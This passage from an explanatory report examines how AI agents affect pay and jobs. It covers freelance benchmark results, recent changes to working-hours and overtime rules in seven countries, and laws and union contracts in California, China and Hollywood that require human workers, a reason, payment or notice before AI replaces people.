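The effect on minimum-wage jobs depends largely on where the young people who were not hired go. If they crowd into shops and restaurants, they could hold down pay in jobs that no agent can do and that pay close to the legal minimum. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew in less exposed occupations, but not by enough to offset the losses elsewhere, and base pay there has moved much as it has in exposed occupations. So far, the data show no sign that crowding has pushed pay down.

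### How much freelance work can agents complete?

The ceiling on pay applies only where an agent can do the work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures this with 240 real projects that people had already completed, most of them by freelancers from Upwork, including product designs, animations, architectural plans and games. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent receives the original brief and files, and three evaluators compare its work with the person's. The agent's work passes if most of them judge that a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

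At launch in October 2025, the best agent passed on 2.5% of the projects. Many of the other submissions had faults such as corrupted files, or an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. By November 2026, the best score had risen to 41.3%, reached by Claude Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

A typical project takes a person 11.5 hours, which costs $83 at the federal minimum wage. Suppose an agent succeeds 41.3% of the time, and a $20-an-hour employee takes 11.4 minutes to check each result, the average for the index's evaluators. If the agent costs less than about $31 per attempt, the most the client would pay a person is below the minimum wage. At Fable 5.2's prices, $31 buys two million tokens (pieces of text) for the model to read and about 375,000 for it to write. If a project needs more than this, the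 client would still pay a person the minimum wage, at least until prices fall again.

The calculation wrongly treats every project as equally hard. At launch, agents did best on audio editing, simple images, reports and charts, and worst on work such as architecture and game development, where they could not check their own results well. If an agent nearly always succeeds at logos and nearly always fails at floor plans, it puts a low ceiling on the logo designer's pay but almost none on the architect's. Easier projects also tend to be cheaper. The 2.5% of projects that the best agent completed at launch accounted for only 1.2% of the total value of all projects.

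Mazeika and colleagues measure this separately as "autoflation," the percentage by which AI lowers the cost of completing the whole set of projects if clients choose the cheapest successful method for each. Suppose three projects cost $100, $200 and $700, and an agent can do the two cheaper ones for $10 each. It completes two-thirds of the projects, but the total cost falls 28%, from $1,000 to $720.

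A score of 41.3% does not mean that 41.3% of freelancers have lost or will lose their work. The index covers 23 of the 64 kinds of work in Upwork's classification and leaves out projects that involve teamwork or talking with the client. Clients also don't know in advance which projects an agent will get right, and may prefer to hire a person who can answer questions and fix mistakes. When the price of an animation falls from $200 to $20, people may order animations they would not have bought at the old price, and some of those will still need a person's help.

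Freelancers can also lose work long before an agent can complete it. Siddiq and Zhang found a 9.6% gap in contracts over the year to March 2026. Halfway through that period, the best agent could complete only 2.5% of the index's projects. Translation is easier for AI than most of those projects, which explains part of the difference. The index also scores agents on whole projects, so it doesn't capture clients who write a first draft with a chatbot and hire someone only to finish it, or who bargain down the price, as Hasan's participants described.

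Upwork could measure the effect on pay more directly. In Siddiq and Zhang's sample, 39% of contracts paid by the hour. If the company tracked hourly rates and hours for the same kind of work over time, it could see whether freelancers are losing hours, hourly pay or both as agents improve.

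## Are governments loosening hours and pay rules because of AI?

Some governments are loosening hours and pay rules, but mostly not because of AI. Since 2024, governments in at least seven countries have loosened these rules or proposed to do so: Japan, South Korea, Germany, Greece, India, Argentina and the United States. AI was clearly part of the argument only in South Korea, where a proposal would let highly paid researchers work longer so that the country can compete in chips and AI. Parliament had not passed it by late November 2026.

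### What would show that AI was the cause?

Governments may loosen hours and pay rules during an AI boom for reasons unrelated to AI, so the first check is whether a minister, lawmaker or lobbyist gave AI as a reason. People don't always state their motives, so the second check is which jobs the change covers. If the motive is fear of competition from AI agents, rules for office work, which agents can do, should loosen before rules for construction.

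The legal form of a change affects how much evidence it leaves. Parliaments debate statutes, and agencies usually publish a draft regulation and invite comments. But an agency can issue a single notice that changes how it enforces a rule, without any change to the text of the law.

### Japan's 45-hour guidance

Japan made a change of this last kind on September 1, 2026. An employer and its workers can sign an agreement that allows up to 45 hours of overtime a month, or more with special provisions, as long as overtime and holiday work together stay below 100 hours, according to News On Japan's *Japan's Revised Labor Guidelines Focus on Workers' Health*. Labor inspectors used to tell even workplaces with such provisions to stay within 45 hours. They now check whether each employer does enough to protect its workers' health.

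Someone with a 40-hour week who works 45 hours of overtime a month works about 50 hours a week in total, and 99 hours of overtime brings the total to about 63. Nobody can lawfully work 63 hours a week all year, because a separate limit generally caps overtime at 720 hours a year.

About 40% of Japanese businesses have agreements that allow up to 100 hours of overtime, but they treated the old 45-hour guidance as on a par with regulation, according to The Straits Times' *Japan to relax overtime regulation under workaholic PM Sanae Takaichi* (2026). A labor ministry official explained that the risk of *karoshi*, or death from overwork, can rise when overtime exceeds 45 hours. Relaxing the guidance therefore changes the rules, even though the statute is the same.

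In its July growth strategy, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's government called for a review of how inspectors oversee working hours. Some industries also asked for more flexibility because they could not find enough workers. In a Japan Chamber of Commerce and Industry survey published in May, about 20% of small and mid-sized businesses said pressure to keep overtime within 45 hours a month restricted their activity. The problem was worst in construction, transport and hospitality.

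Employees did not seem to want longer hours. News On Japan's *Japanese Workers Prefer 10 Hours Less Overtime* describes a survey of more than 20,000 full-time employees, who averaged 23.8 hours of overtime a month and wanted 14.1. The average is well below 45 hours, so the new guidance probably matters most to a minority who already work long days. Zenroren, a national union confederation, called the change an "unacceptable shift away from" the policy of shortening hours.

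Governments gave growth and labor shortages as their reasons, and the industries that complained most do physical work that a software agent cannot take over. Neither fact suggests that AI was the cause.

### South Korea's 52-hour week

South Korea limits the working week to 52 hours: 40 regular hours and up to 12 of overtime. In June 2026, President Lee Jae Myung's government announced a plan for industrial zones outside the Seoul area. In *Why labor disputes are stalling Korea's regional industrial ambitions*, Lim (2026) describes an 800 trillion won ($594 billion) chip cluster in the southwest and projects in AI data centers and "physical AI," which usually means AI that controls robots and other machines.

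By early July South Korea's government was considering exempting researchers in new tech zones from the 52-hour limit, Wang (2026) reported in *South Korea weighs longer hours for chip R&D in new tech zones*. The trade ministry had been drafting labor exemptions from suggestions by business groups, according to Yi (2026) in *Labor deregulation push for megaproject zones sparks backlash*. The exemptions would also let companies keep people on fixed-term contracts for four years instead of two, use agency workers in more jobs, and average working hours over six months instead of one. In August the labor minister said the package was not final and promised to talk to the unions, Jung (2026) reported in *Labor minister says chip megacluster deregulation plan still not finalized*.

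A lawmaker from the ruling Democratic Party put the hours exemption into a bill in October. It would cover people who develop new products or technologies and whose employment income is in the top 3%, according to *Ruling party introduces chip cluster bill as union opposes labor exemptions* (Jung, 2026). According to Lim, it would also cover managers. An employee and employer could sign an agreement that sets hours, breaks, days off and overtime outside the limits of the Labor Standards Act.

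Such an agreement could affect pay as well as hours, since Korean law normally requires a 50% premium for overtime. Suppose an engineer's regular rate is the equivalent of $50 an hour. A 52-hour week pays $2,900, with $2,000 for the first 40 hours and $900 for the other 12. If the agreement dropped the premium, a 60-hour week would pay $3,000, so the engineer would work eight more hours for another $100. The Korean Confederation of Trade Unions has warned of long hours without overtime pay in the zones.

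On the day the party introduced the bill, its floor leader said the party would also submit a version without the labor exemptions. By November 23, four competing bills had stalled in the National Assembly. Earlier in the year, the same party had kept an exemption from the 52-hour week out of a separate chip bill.

Both of the South Korean ministries involved cite AI in their arguments. The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) reports in *韓國研議放寬52小時工時制 半導體研發人員擬納「白領豁免」* that the trade ministry thinks chip and AI research is moving so fast that a fixed weekly limit on hours could hold companies back. The labor ministry is more cautious and has promised an approach that makes industries such as chips and AI more competitive while keeping working conditions healthy.

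AI is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. Korean business groups had long asked for such changes. In March 2025, the government had already doubled the length of the special permits that let chip companies' researchers work more than 52 hours a week, from three months to six. Arms manufacturers also want longer hours, which they say they need because of a shortage of workers, but the government refused to relax the rules for a single industry, according to *Defense export boom runs into overtime rule hurdle* (Bahk, 2026). Employers would probably be asking for longer hours even without AI, but the race to build it has made their request more urgent and given them a better argument.

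It is unclear whether longer hours would help. The labor ministry points out that the large chipmakers are doing well under the 52-hour limit. 何 also notes that Taiwan's chip plants run around the clock by rotating shifts, without lengthening each person's day. That works for a production line, but a researcher cannot as easily hand over a half-finished design problem.

The Federation of Korean Trade Unions predicts that exceptions for the zones "will inevitably become the norm." A rule for the top 3% of earners is narrow, and they can bargain better than most workers. But the proposal Yi described in July was for chip researchers, while the bill Lim describes also covers managers and other researchers, so the unions have some reason to worry.

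### Germany's eight-hour day

Germany introduced the eight-hour day in 1918. Employees may work up to ten hours in a day if they average eight hours a day over six months or 24 weeks. The government wants to allow a weekly limit instead of the daily one, based on the EU's 48-hour average, and to keep the 11 hours of rest between shifts. *Wochenhöchstarbeitszeit statt Tagesgrenze* (2026) notes that this could make 12-hour days possible.

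Chancellor Friedrich Merz defended the plan at an employers' conference in October, citing companies where people work 12 hours a day, three days a week. That is only 36 hours a week, but the present law generally forbids it because each day exceeds ten hours. A weekly limit would allow it, since 12 hours of work leave 12 for rest. It would also let an employer ask for several 12-hour days in a busy week and make up for them later.

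A more cautious draft, which leaked from the labor ministry in June, would let collective agreements replace the daily limit with a weekly one (Koch, 2026, *Änderungen am 8-Stunden-Tag*). The eight-hour day would remain the general rule, and employers would have to record working time electronically (Angene, 2026, *Germany prepares shift to weekly working time limits (update)*). The draft would therefore loosen the limit on hours but make violations easier to prove.

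The draft satisfied neither unions nor employers. Unions argue that the present law is already flexible enough. Simmons & Simmons' *Working Time Act* (2026) reports sharp criticism from employers and from the labor minister's coalition partners, who wanted more flexibility. One likely reason for this criticism is that employers without a collective agreement might gain nothing from the draft.

As of November 9, the hours reform had still not reached the cabinet, and the governing parties could not agree on its terms, according to Glas Slavonije's *Uvodi li Njemačka radni dan dulji od osam sati?* (2026). The labor minister, Bärbel Bas, had resigned the day before Merz's speech. On November 18 the cabinet approved changes to employment law that would allow fixed-term contracts of up to four years. The government said it was responding to "current economic challenges," according to Stuttgarter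 Zeitung's *Änderungen beim Arbeitsrecht*.

The main reason given for the hours reform is flexibility for companies and employees. According to Simmons & Simmons' *German Working Time Act*, the economics ministry included the weekly limit in its National Tourism Strategy in January 2026. Hotels and restaurants have busy and quiet days with or without AI, which makes it less likely that AI agents prompted the plan.

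### Longer days in Greece, India and Argentina

Three other governments have changed their laws to permit longer working days.

| Place | Before | After | Legal form | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 13-hour days only by combining two employers | 13 hours for one employer, on up to 37 days a year | Statute, October 2025 | Flexibility and higher earnings for those who want extra hours |
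| Gujarat, India | 9 hours a day in factories | 12 hours a day, still within 48 a week | State ordinance, July 2025 | Investment and jobs |
| Argentina | 8 hours a day or 48 a week, with limited room to vary | Agreements can average hours over time, with 12 hours' rest between shifts | Statute, February 2026 | More formal employment and lower costs for employers |

Greece allows the longer day only if the employee consents and receives a 40% premium. An employer would pay someone on €10 an hour €14 for each extra hour. Greek unions object that consent means little when employees fear losing their jobs.

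In Gujarat, workers can complete the 48-hour week in four 12-hour days, so a factory can run around the clock with two shifts a day instead of three. The state was competing for factories, and other Indian states have made or proposed similar changes. In Argentina, where a large share of workers have no registered job, President Javier Milei's government presented the hours rules as part of a broad labor reform meant to encourage legal hiring. The main union confederation called a general strike against the reform.

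All three governments had ordinary economic reasons for these laws, and their employers had wanted more flexible hours long before AI agents existed. Greece had also introduced a six-day week for some businesses in 2024, citing a shrinking population and a shortage of skilled workers. A government that expected software to replace many of its workers would have little reason to worry about a shortage.

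### Contractor and overtime rules in the United States

US federal law does not limit how many hours adults can work, so the disputes there are about who has a right to the minimum wage and overtime pay.

In January 2024, under President Biden, the Department of Labor adopted a test for independent contractors that weighed six factors together, none decisive. In May 2025, under President Trump, it told its investigators to stop using that test. As in Japan, the agency changed its enforcement without changing the text, though American workers could still rely on the 2024 rule in lawsuits. In February 2026, the department proposed replacing the 2024 rule with a test that gives most weight to control over the work and the worker's opportunity for profit or loss.

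Business groups argue that a test with two main factors gives more predictable results, and that many people prefer to work for themselves. Unions reply that the test would make it easier to misclassify employees as contractors. Both sides made much the same arguments about ride-hailing drivers years before AI agents existed.

The overtime dispute is about a 2024 Labor Department rule that would have raised the salary threshold for exemptions to $1,128 a week. A first increase, to $844, took effect in July 2024. Texas and several business groups sued and won that November, before the second increase. The court held that Congress had based the exemption on people's duties and that the department had let salary override them. The return to $684 in May 2026 therefore only brought the regulations into line with earlier court rulings.

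Employers had complained that the higher threshold would raise their costs and force them to track the hours of junior managers. Unions wanted it because a low threshold lets companies give people a manager's title and work them long hours without overtime pay. The department had estimated that about 4 million workers would benefit in the first year.

A third change, proposed by the department in July 2025, would remove federal minimum-wage and overtime protection from most aides who work for home care agencies, returning them to their position before 2015. The department argued that the protection makes care more expensive and harder for older and disabled people to get. Unions expect lower pay to drive aides away. Fear of replacement by AI is a poor explanation for this proposal, because physical care such as helping someone out of bed is among the hardest work for an AI agent to do.

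The main reasons given for the three American changes were legal clarity, a court ruling and the cost of care. But a rule adopted for reasons unrelated to AI can still affect people who work with it. Suppose an employee earns $1,000 a week for 40 hours and works another ten hours supervising AI agents. Under the $1,128 threshold, the employer would have owed $375 for the extra hours, regardless of the employee's duties. With the threshold at $684, the employer owes nothing for them if the employee's duties meet the test for an exemption.

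### Replacement, shortage or a race?

Governments might loosen labor law because they fear that AI agents will replace people, or because they want their engineers to work longer in a race to build AI.

A government that fears AI agents will replace workers has a reason to make people cheaper to employ, for example by holding down the minimum wage, but not a good reason to lengthen the working week. If a company needs 4,000 hours of work a week, it can employ 100 people for 40 hours each or 80 people for 50, so allowing the longer week would add to the job losses the government expects. In the 1930s, mass unemployment led governments to try to shorten hours.

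A labor shortage explains longer hours much better. A builder who cannot find another worker has to either turn down the job or ask current staff to stay late. Korea's arms manufacturers and the businesses that spoke to the Japan Chamber of Commerce and Industry described similar situations. Agents would ease such a shortage if they could do the missing work, so employers' requests for longer hours suggest that agents cannot yet do enough of it, at least in these industries. The economy could still have too many office workers and too few builders.

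The race to build AI also involves a shortage, but of a small number of specialists. South Korea's proposed exemption would cover the top 3% of earners, who are presumably among the hardest to replace. Their employers want them to work longer hours because no other person or software can yet do the same work.

Changes in the law probably understate this second pressure, because the race can lead to looser laws only where a government limits hours. A San Francisco startup can ask its engineers to work 72 hours a week without lobbying anyone, but a Korean chipmaker needs an exemption or a special permit for the same schedule.

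These seven countries are on the list because they loosened a rule or tried to, so they also do not prove a worldwide trend toward weaker protection. Over the same period, the EU adopted its Platform Work Directive to strengthen the rights of platform workers. Germany raised its minimum wage from €12.82 to €13.90 an hour in January 2026, while its government was still arguing about the eight-hour day.

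The governments' stated reasons support AI as a cause in only one of the seven countries, and only in part. No government's stated reasons suggest that it is weakening hours or pay rules because it fears that agents will replace people. An unstated AI motive is hardest to rule out for the American contractor rule, because the rule covers office and online work that agents can do, and companies may want contractors to fix the agents' mistakes. The comments that companies and trade associations sent to the Department of Labor could provide evidence of such a motive, if any of them mentioned AI agents as a reason to support the change.

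## Can statutes and union contracts keep work for people?

Rules on hours and pay protect people who have jobs, but they don't stop employers from replacing those people with AI agents. A statute or union contract can restrict that choice by requiring a human for certain work, a valid reason for a dismissal, a payment for automated work, or advance notice of layoffs.

At the help desk described earlier, an agent costs $500 a week, and people doing the same work cost $2,520. Each kind of rule would affect the employer's decision differently.

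| Rule | What the employer must do | Effect at the help desk |
|---|---|---|
| Require a human | Keep a person in the post | Staffing still costs $2,520 a week |
| Require a reason | Show a ground for dismissal that the law accepts | Current staff may keep their jobs, but the agent can take over when they leave |
| Require payment | Pay a set amount for using the agent | People are cheaper if the payment is above $2,020 a week |
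| Require notice | Warn staff 60 days in advance | The employer may lose about $17,300 in savings, once |

### Requiring a human

California adopted two laws of this kind for education in 2026. *AB 2148* (CalMatters, 2026) defines public school employees and contractors who provide services in public schools as natural persons, the legal term for human beings. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on June 30, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to EdSource's *New California law ensures K-12 students are being taught by humans* (2026).

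The other law, *SB 928* (CalMatters, 2026), applies to California State University. It requires every professor, lecturer, librarian, counselor and coach there, and the instructor of record for each course, to be a person. Newsom signed it on August 27. The text gives no start date, so under California's usual rule it would also take effect on January 1, 2027. Neither law sets a penalty of its own.

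No legislator voted against either bill on the floor, perhaps because the bills changed so little. KALW's *New bill would halt AI from replacing Cal State professors* (2026) found few examples of Cal State trying to replace faculty with AI. The university pays $13 million a year for a version of ChatGPT, and SB 928 lets employees keep using such tools.

SB 928 requires a person for each course but does not limit how many students that person can teach. Suppose ten lecturers teach 40 students each. If AI takes over the grading and answers most questions, one lecturer could be the instructor of record for all 400, and the other nine could lose their jobs without any breach of the law. A limit on class size would close this gap, and a union could negotiate one.

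A school could similarly employ fewer teachers and buy tutoring software. A court might then have to decide whether the software company is a "contractor performing services" under AB 2148, since a company is not a natural person. An early draft of the bill would also have let educators refuse to use educational technology, but legislators removed that part because of concerns about how it would work.

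California has reserved some work in other professions too. *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026) reports that a law Newsom signed in September bars lawyers from handing core legal work, such as drafting briefs, to AI. Another keeps licensed health workers in charge of clinical decisions, according to *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026). The amount of work such a rule preserves depends on how long the reserved task takes. If a doctor needs only one minute to approve an AI recommendation, the doctor is still in charge, but the hospital may need fewer doctors.

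One objection to requiring human workers is that customers or taxpayers have to pay for them. New Jersey has banned self-service gas pumps since 1949, so stations there still employ attendants. The economists Ronald Johnson and Charles Romeo estimated in 2000 that the bans in New Jersey and Oregon raised prices by a few cents per gallon. An attendant serves many cars an hour, which keeps the cost per customer low. The price increase would be much larger for work that takes a person several hours per customer, such as preparing a tax return.

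Customers may get some benefit for the higher price. Senator Sabrina Cervantes' *Cervantes’ Bill to Prevent California State University Faculty from Being Replaced* defends SB 928 as a way to protect the personal connection between faculty and students. That is a good argument for teaching and nursing but a poor one for checking invoices, where the only clear benefit of requiring a human is preserving the job.

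Employers can also move some kinds of work, such as call centers, to another state or country, though a public school has to teach children where they live. A rule that requires a human does not necessarily require a local one, so the restaurant cashier who takes New York orders from Manila could satisfy it.

### Human review of firing decisions

The most prominent of California's September laws requires human oversight of discipline and dismissal. Under the text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system for these decisions. If the employer relies mainly on such a system, a human must check the result against other evidence, such as a supervisor's evaluation, the employee's work or witness interviews. The employer may not use a result that the reviewer finds inaccurate or can't confirm.

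The employer must tell the employee in writing that software was the main basis for the decision, and the employee can ask for a description of the data the software used. In court, if the other side shows that an automated system played a part, the employer has to prove that it followed the law or did not rely mainly on the system.

SB 947 takes effect on July 1, 2027. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, though enforcers can also seek court orders and punitive damages. A union contract can waive the law if it does so explicitly and provides its own protection from algorithmic management.

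SB 947 does not stop an employer from replacing people with AI. If a company's managers decide to replace the support department with an agent, the company has not relied solely on software, because humans made the decision. The law helps an employee whom software wrongly rates as slow, but not a good employee who costs more than an agent.

The law is also narrower than earlier versions. Newsom vetoed a similar bill in October 2025 because he considered it too broad, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025). Drafts of SB 947 covered "workers" and the "deactivation" of their accounts, and one let workers sue for damages. The final version covers employees and leaves enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. Self-employed drivers, who may lose their income when an app closes their account, are therefore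 unlikely to benefit.

California has gone further than other states in regulating AI at work. Tech Times UK's *California Targets AI Bosses With New Laws on Firings, Bathroom Snooping* (2026) describes the laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Illinois and Texas as more limited.

### Requiring a reason

Most American employers can dismiss someone without giving a reason, so US courts rarely have to decide whether AI is a good enough reason. The question does come up in China, because employers there need a legal ground to end a contract early.

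One such ground is a major change in "objective circumstances" that makes the contract impossible to carry out. The employer must first try to agree on new terms with the employee. In December 2025, Beijing's labor authorities published an arbitration decision about a man who collected map data by hand. His employer switched to automated collection, closed his department and dismissed him on this ground. The arbitrators ruled the dismissal unlawful because adopting AI was the company's own business choice, not an unforeseeable outside event.

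A court in Hangzhou applied similar reasoning in a case it publicized in April 2026. A technology company had offered a lower position to an employee whose work AI could do. His pay would have fallen from 25,000 to 15,000 yuan a month. He refused, and the company dismissed him. The court did not accept that AI was a sufficient reason for the dismissal, or that a 40% pay cut was a reasonable alternative.

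These decisions concern individual dismissals on one legal ground, so they do not bar Chinese companies from ever replacing workers with AI, as some news reports suggested. China's Labor Contract Law separately allows large layoffs after a "major technological innovation" if the employer still has too many staff after changing their contracts. The employer must then consult employees and report the plan to the authorities. Courts elsewhere in China do not have to follow the Hangzhou decision, although published cases influence other judges. French law is more permissive on this point, since it lists technological change among the valid economic reasons for dismissal.

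In practice, a rule like China's often makes dismissal more expensive rather than preventing it. An employee with ten years' service who earns 10,000 yuan a month would normally receive 100,000 yuan in severance after a lawful dismissal of this kind. After an unlawful one, the employee can ask for the job back or take double severance of 200,000 yuan. If an agent saves the employer 9,000 yuan a month, the employer recovers the extra 100,000 yuan in about 11 months. That may persuade the employer to consider retraining, but it won't save the job if the agent does the work well and the employee accepts the money.

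Dismissal rules also help people who already have jobs more than those looking for one. The simulated ban on dismissals in *Displacement Is Endogenous* had this weakness. Payroll data from Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that it matters in practice, since young Americans in exposed occupations have lost out mainly through reduced hiring. A dismissal rule could even reduce hiring further if employers hesitate to take on people they may later struggle to dismiss.

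Employers can avoid a rule against replacing employees with AI by using workers it doesn't cover. In *Outsourcing at Will* (2003), the economist David Autor estimated that US state court rulings that made it harder to dismiss employees without good cause explained as much as 20% of the growth in temporary agency work between 1973 and 1995. A rule against AI replacement would give firms a similar reason to use agency staff or contractors, whom they can drop when an AI agent is ready.

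### Requiring payment

Hollywood actors have the best-known contract that makes employers pay for automated work. SAG-AFTRA, the US screen actors' union, negotiated it with the major studios after a strike in 2023. It covers digital replicas, which are computer-generated versions of real performers.

The most precise rule applies when a studio makes a replica with an actor's participation while employing them on a film. If the studio uses the replica for scenes in that film that the actor did not perform, it needs the actor's consent and must pay for the days the actor would have worked. For an actor who earns $1,200 a day, scenes that would have taken three days to shoot cost the studio $3,600 whether the actor or the replica appears in them. If the studio builds a replica from existing material, without the actor's participation, it needs consent and must negotiate a price, but the day-based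 formula does not apply.

The formula removes the studio's saving on the actor's pay, which makes replacement less attractive. But the studio may still save on the set, crew and travel, and the payment doesn't help the makeup artist who would have worked those three days. The formula also requires an estimate of how long people would have taken. Film producers can make one because they schedule shooting days anyway, but most other industries would find it harder.

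Fully synthetic performers are a bigger threat to actors because they are not based on any one person whom the studio would have to pay or ask for consent. The 2023 agreement required studios to notify the union and give it a chance to bargain before using one. Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated actor, drew wide attention in 2025. Before the next negotiations, the union discussed a fee, which the press called the "Tilly tax," that studios would pay whenever they used a synthetic performer.

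The 2026 agreement, which runs from July 1, 2026 to June 30, 2030 according to Screen Daily, did not include the fee. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* reports that producers state they do not intend to use synthetic performers in human roles unless this would bring "significant additional value" to the film or program. The terms also bar producers from using a replica to replace a performer during a strike.

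The contract does not define "significant additional value." According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*, a producer has to show that the synthetic performer adds such value over both a union actor and a digital replica of one. The union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, sees very little difference between what replicas and synthetic performers can do. If he is right, few synthetic performers would pass the test.

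If the two sides can't agree, the union can ask an arbitrator for damages, which may exceed what a human actor would have earned. If a studio risked paying only $3,600, it would lose nothing by breaking the rule. A fixed fee would be more predictable, but a studio could treat it as an ordinary production cost and use as many synthetic performers as it could afford.

Much depends on whether arbitrators count lower costs as added value. The union could reasonably argue that a cheaper performer adds value for the studio, not for the film. The agreement is only a few months old, so there is little evidence yet of how well it protects acting jobs. It also does not bind studios without a union contract, which can use synthetic performers freely.

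Governments can also pay employers to keep people. Merchant describes a new California tax credit for local news outlets, worth $20,000 for each of the first five full-time reporters and $15,000 for each one after that. Matt Pearce, whose organization pushed for the law, told Merchant that it "literally changes the math of automation." If one of the first five reporters costs $60,000 a year, the credit reduces that to $40,000, so replacing the reporter with AI saves the outlet money only if the AI can do the job for less than $40,000.

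Pearce is right about the incentive, but the state also pays for reporters whom the outlets would have kept anyway. If outlets would have kept nine out of ten subsidized reporters without the credit, each job saved would cost taxpayers up to $200,000 a year. A tax on automation would create the same incentive by making the software more expensive.

### Requiring notice

Notice rules let an employer replace people but require it to tell them first. California already required 60 days' notice of mass layoffs, but employers did not have to identify AI as a cause, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

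CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026) adds that requirement where AI or other automation is wholly or substantially responsible for layoffs. The notice must give the number of layoffs due to automation, the occupations and locations affected, the tasks the technology will take over, and the type of system. The state's Employment Development Department will publish a summary every three months. Newsom signed the bill on September 30. Its text sets no effective date, so it should take effect on January 1, 2027.

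The law applies to workplaces that have employed at least 75 people in the past year. It covers closures, long-distance relocations and mass layoffs, which it defines as layoffs of at least 50 employees within 30 days. An employer that dismisses 49 people in January and another 49 in March may therefore not have to report either group. The civil penalty is currently at most $500 a day, or $30,000 if the employer gives none of the required 60 days' notice, in addition to any back pay owed.

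Earlier drafts would have done more to keep people employed. One would have required 90 days' notice when automation affected 25 workers or a quarter of the workforce, whichever was less. People who lost their jobs at employers with more than 100 workers would have had the first chance to bid for other positions. The final law gives employees information but no claim to another job.

Drafts also required employers to report when they permanently stopped hiring for an occupation because of AI. Such a rule could have covered a company like SpaceXSI, which handled more support tickets without hiring. The final law replaces this requirement with a state study of AI's effects on hiring, due by January 1, 2028. The new quarterly figures will therefore not include reduced hiring.

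They may also miss many layoffs. New York added a question about automation to its own layoff notices in March 2025. Bloomberg reported almost a year later that none of the roughly 160 companies filing notices had answered yes. Perhaps AI caused none of those layoffs, but a company can easily attribute a layoff to restructuring or weak demand, and has little reason to invite bad publicity.

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed both SB 947 and SB 951 because of compliance costs and possible penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). SB 951 probably adds little cost, since employers already have to send the notice and only need to add a few details about automation.

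Earlier notice would give employees more influence. By two months before a layoff, the company has usually chosen its system and planned around it, so notice at that point mainly gives people time to look for work. If a union learns of the system before the company buys it, the union can still negotiate over retraining, staffing or whether to buy it. Merchant reports that Newsom vetoed a bill requiring public employers to give unions 45 days' notice before buying or introducing AI that affected their members' work.

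### Rules for a whole industry

Union contracts can combine all these approaches. *Testimony of Sara Steffens*, a statement to a US House subcommittee, says some contracts already require employers to disclose their use of AI, have humans review automated decisions and limit layoffs when AI replaces workers. But only about 10% of American workers belong to a union. A company with such a contract may also lose business to a competitor that can automate freely.

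Sectoral bargaining addresses both problems by producing one agreement for an industry instead of one for each employer. An industry standards board reaches a similar result through government. Representatives of workers, employers and usually the public sit on the board, which sets or recommends minimum standards for every employer it covers, unionized or not. The Roosevelt Institute, a progressive US think tank, proposed both sectoral bargaining and standards boards in November 2026.

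A board for call centers, for instance, could require one person on duty for every 20 conversations that AI agents handle at once, or set the severance pay that employers owe when they automate a job. Every call center it covers would face the same cost, so none could undercut the others by ignoring the standard. Call centers in other states or countries could still undercut them, so a board would have more power over restaurants, hospitals and other workplaces that must be near their customers.

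Sectoral bargaining can extend a contract's reach. About one in ten French employees belongs to a union, but industry agreements cover nearly all employees because the government extends the agreements to employers that did not sign. US states would have trouble copying this, since federal law governs collective bargaining for most private-sector employees. They have more freedom to set minimum standards, so several have created standards boards instead.

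California's Fast Food Council is the best-known example. The 2023 law that created it set a $20 minimum wage for large fast-food chains and gave the council power to raise it. Dube's estimates suggest that the new wage did not necessarily eliminate many jobs, but they provide little evidence about the effects of a board that restricts automation. A restaurant can cover higher wages by raising its prices slightly, whereas a call center would face a much larger expense if it had to keep people in jobs that an AI agent could do for a fifth of the cost.

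Such boards could also protect established companies from new ones. A call center that already employs 1,000 people can easily meet a rule requiring one person for every 20 conversations, and may welcome the rule if a startup with five employees can't meet it. A board could exempt small firms, as California does by applying its fast-food wage only to chains with at least 60 locations nationwide. But a startup that uses agents can serve as many customers as a large company while employing very few people, so an exemption for AI would have to depend on how much work a firm does rather than how many people it employs.

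## How could the gains from AI agents reach workers as shorter hours or higher income?

A country can let AI agents do part of the work in a job and share the gains among people, instead of keeping agents out of the job. People could receive their share as a shorter working week, higher pay, or money that doesn't depend on wages. In each case, employers, investors or customers get less than they otherwise would.

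### Where a 25% gain can go

If output per hour rises by 25%, people can produce in 32 hours what used to take 40. If they then work 32 hours, their weekly pay stays the same only if their hourly pay also rises by 25%. Someone who earned $20 an hour, or $800 a week, needs $25 an hour to earn $800 in 32 hours. At the old rate, they would earn $640, or 20% less.

Suppose this employee used to produce services worth $1,200 a week, which left $400 for the employer's other costs and profit.

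| Arrangement | Hours | Hourly pay | Weekly pay | Value of output | Left for the employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 40 | $20 | $800 | $1,200 | $400 |
| Same hours, same pay | 40 | $20 | $800 | $1,500 | $700 |
| Same hours, higher pay | 40 | $25 | $1,000 | $1,500 | $500 |
| Shorter week, same weekly pay | 32 | $25 | $800 | $1,200 | $400 |
| Shorter week, same hourly pay | 32 | $20 | $640 | $1,200 | $560 |

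An employer that agrees to 32 hours at full pay still has $400 a week left, but now has to pay for the AI out of that money. If it keeps the old hours and pay, it has $700. The employee therefore needs some way to make the employer give up $300 a week, such as a union, a law or another job offer. The gain may also go to customers. If every competitor uses the same AI and prices fall by 20%, 40 hours of work bring in $1,200 again and 32 hours bring in only $960.

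The Danish chatbot study suggests that employees get little without such leverage, since only 3% to 7% of the gains reached them there. At that share, a 25% productivity gain would raise hourly pay by 0.75% to 1.75%, enough to shorten a 40-hour week by 18 to 41 minutes without cutting weekly pay. Chatbots also saved only about an hour a week, far less than the eight hours that a 32-hour week requires.

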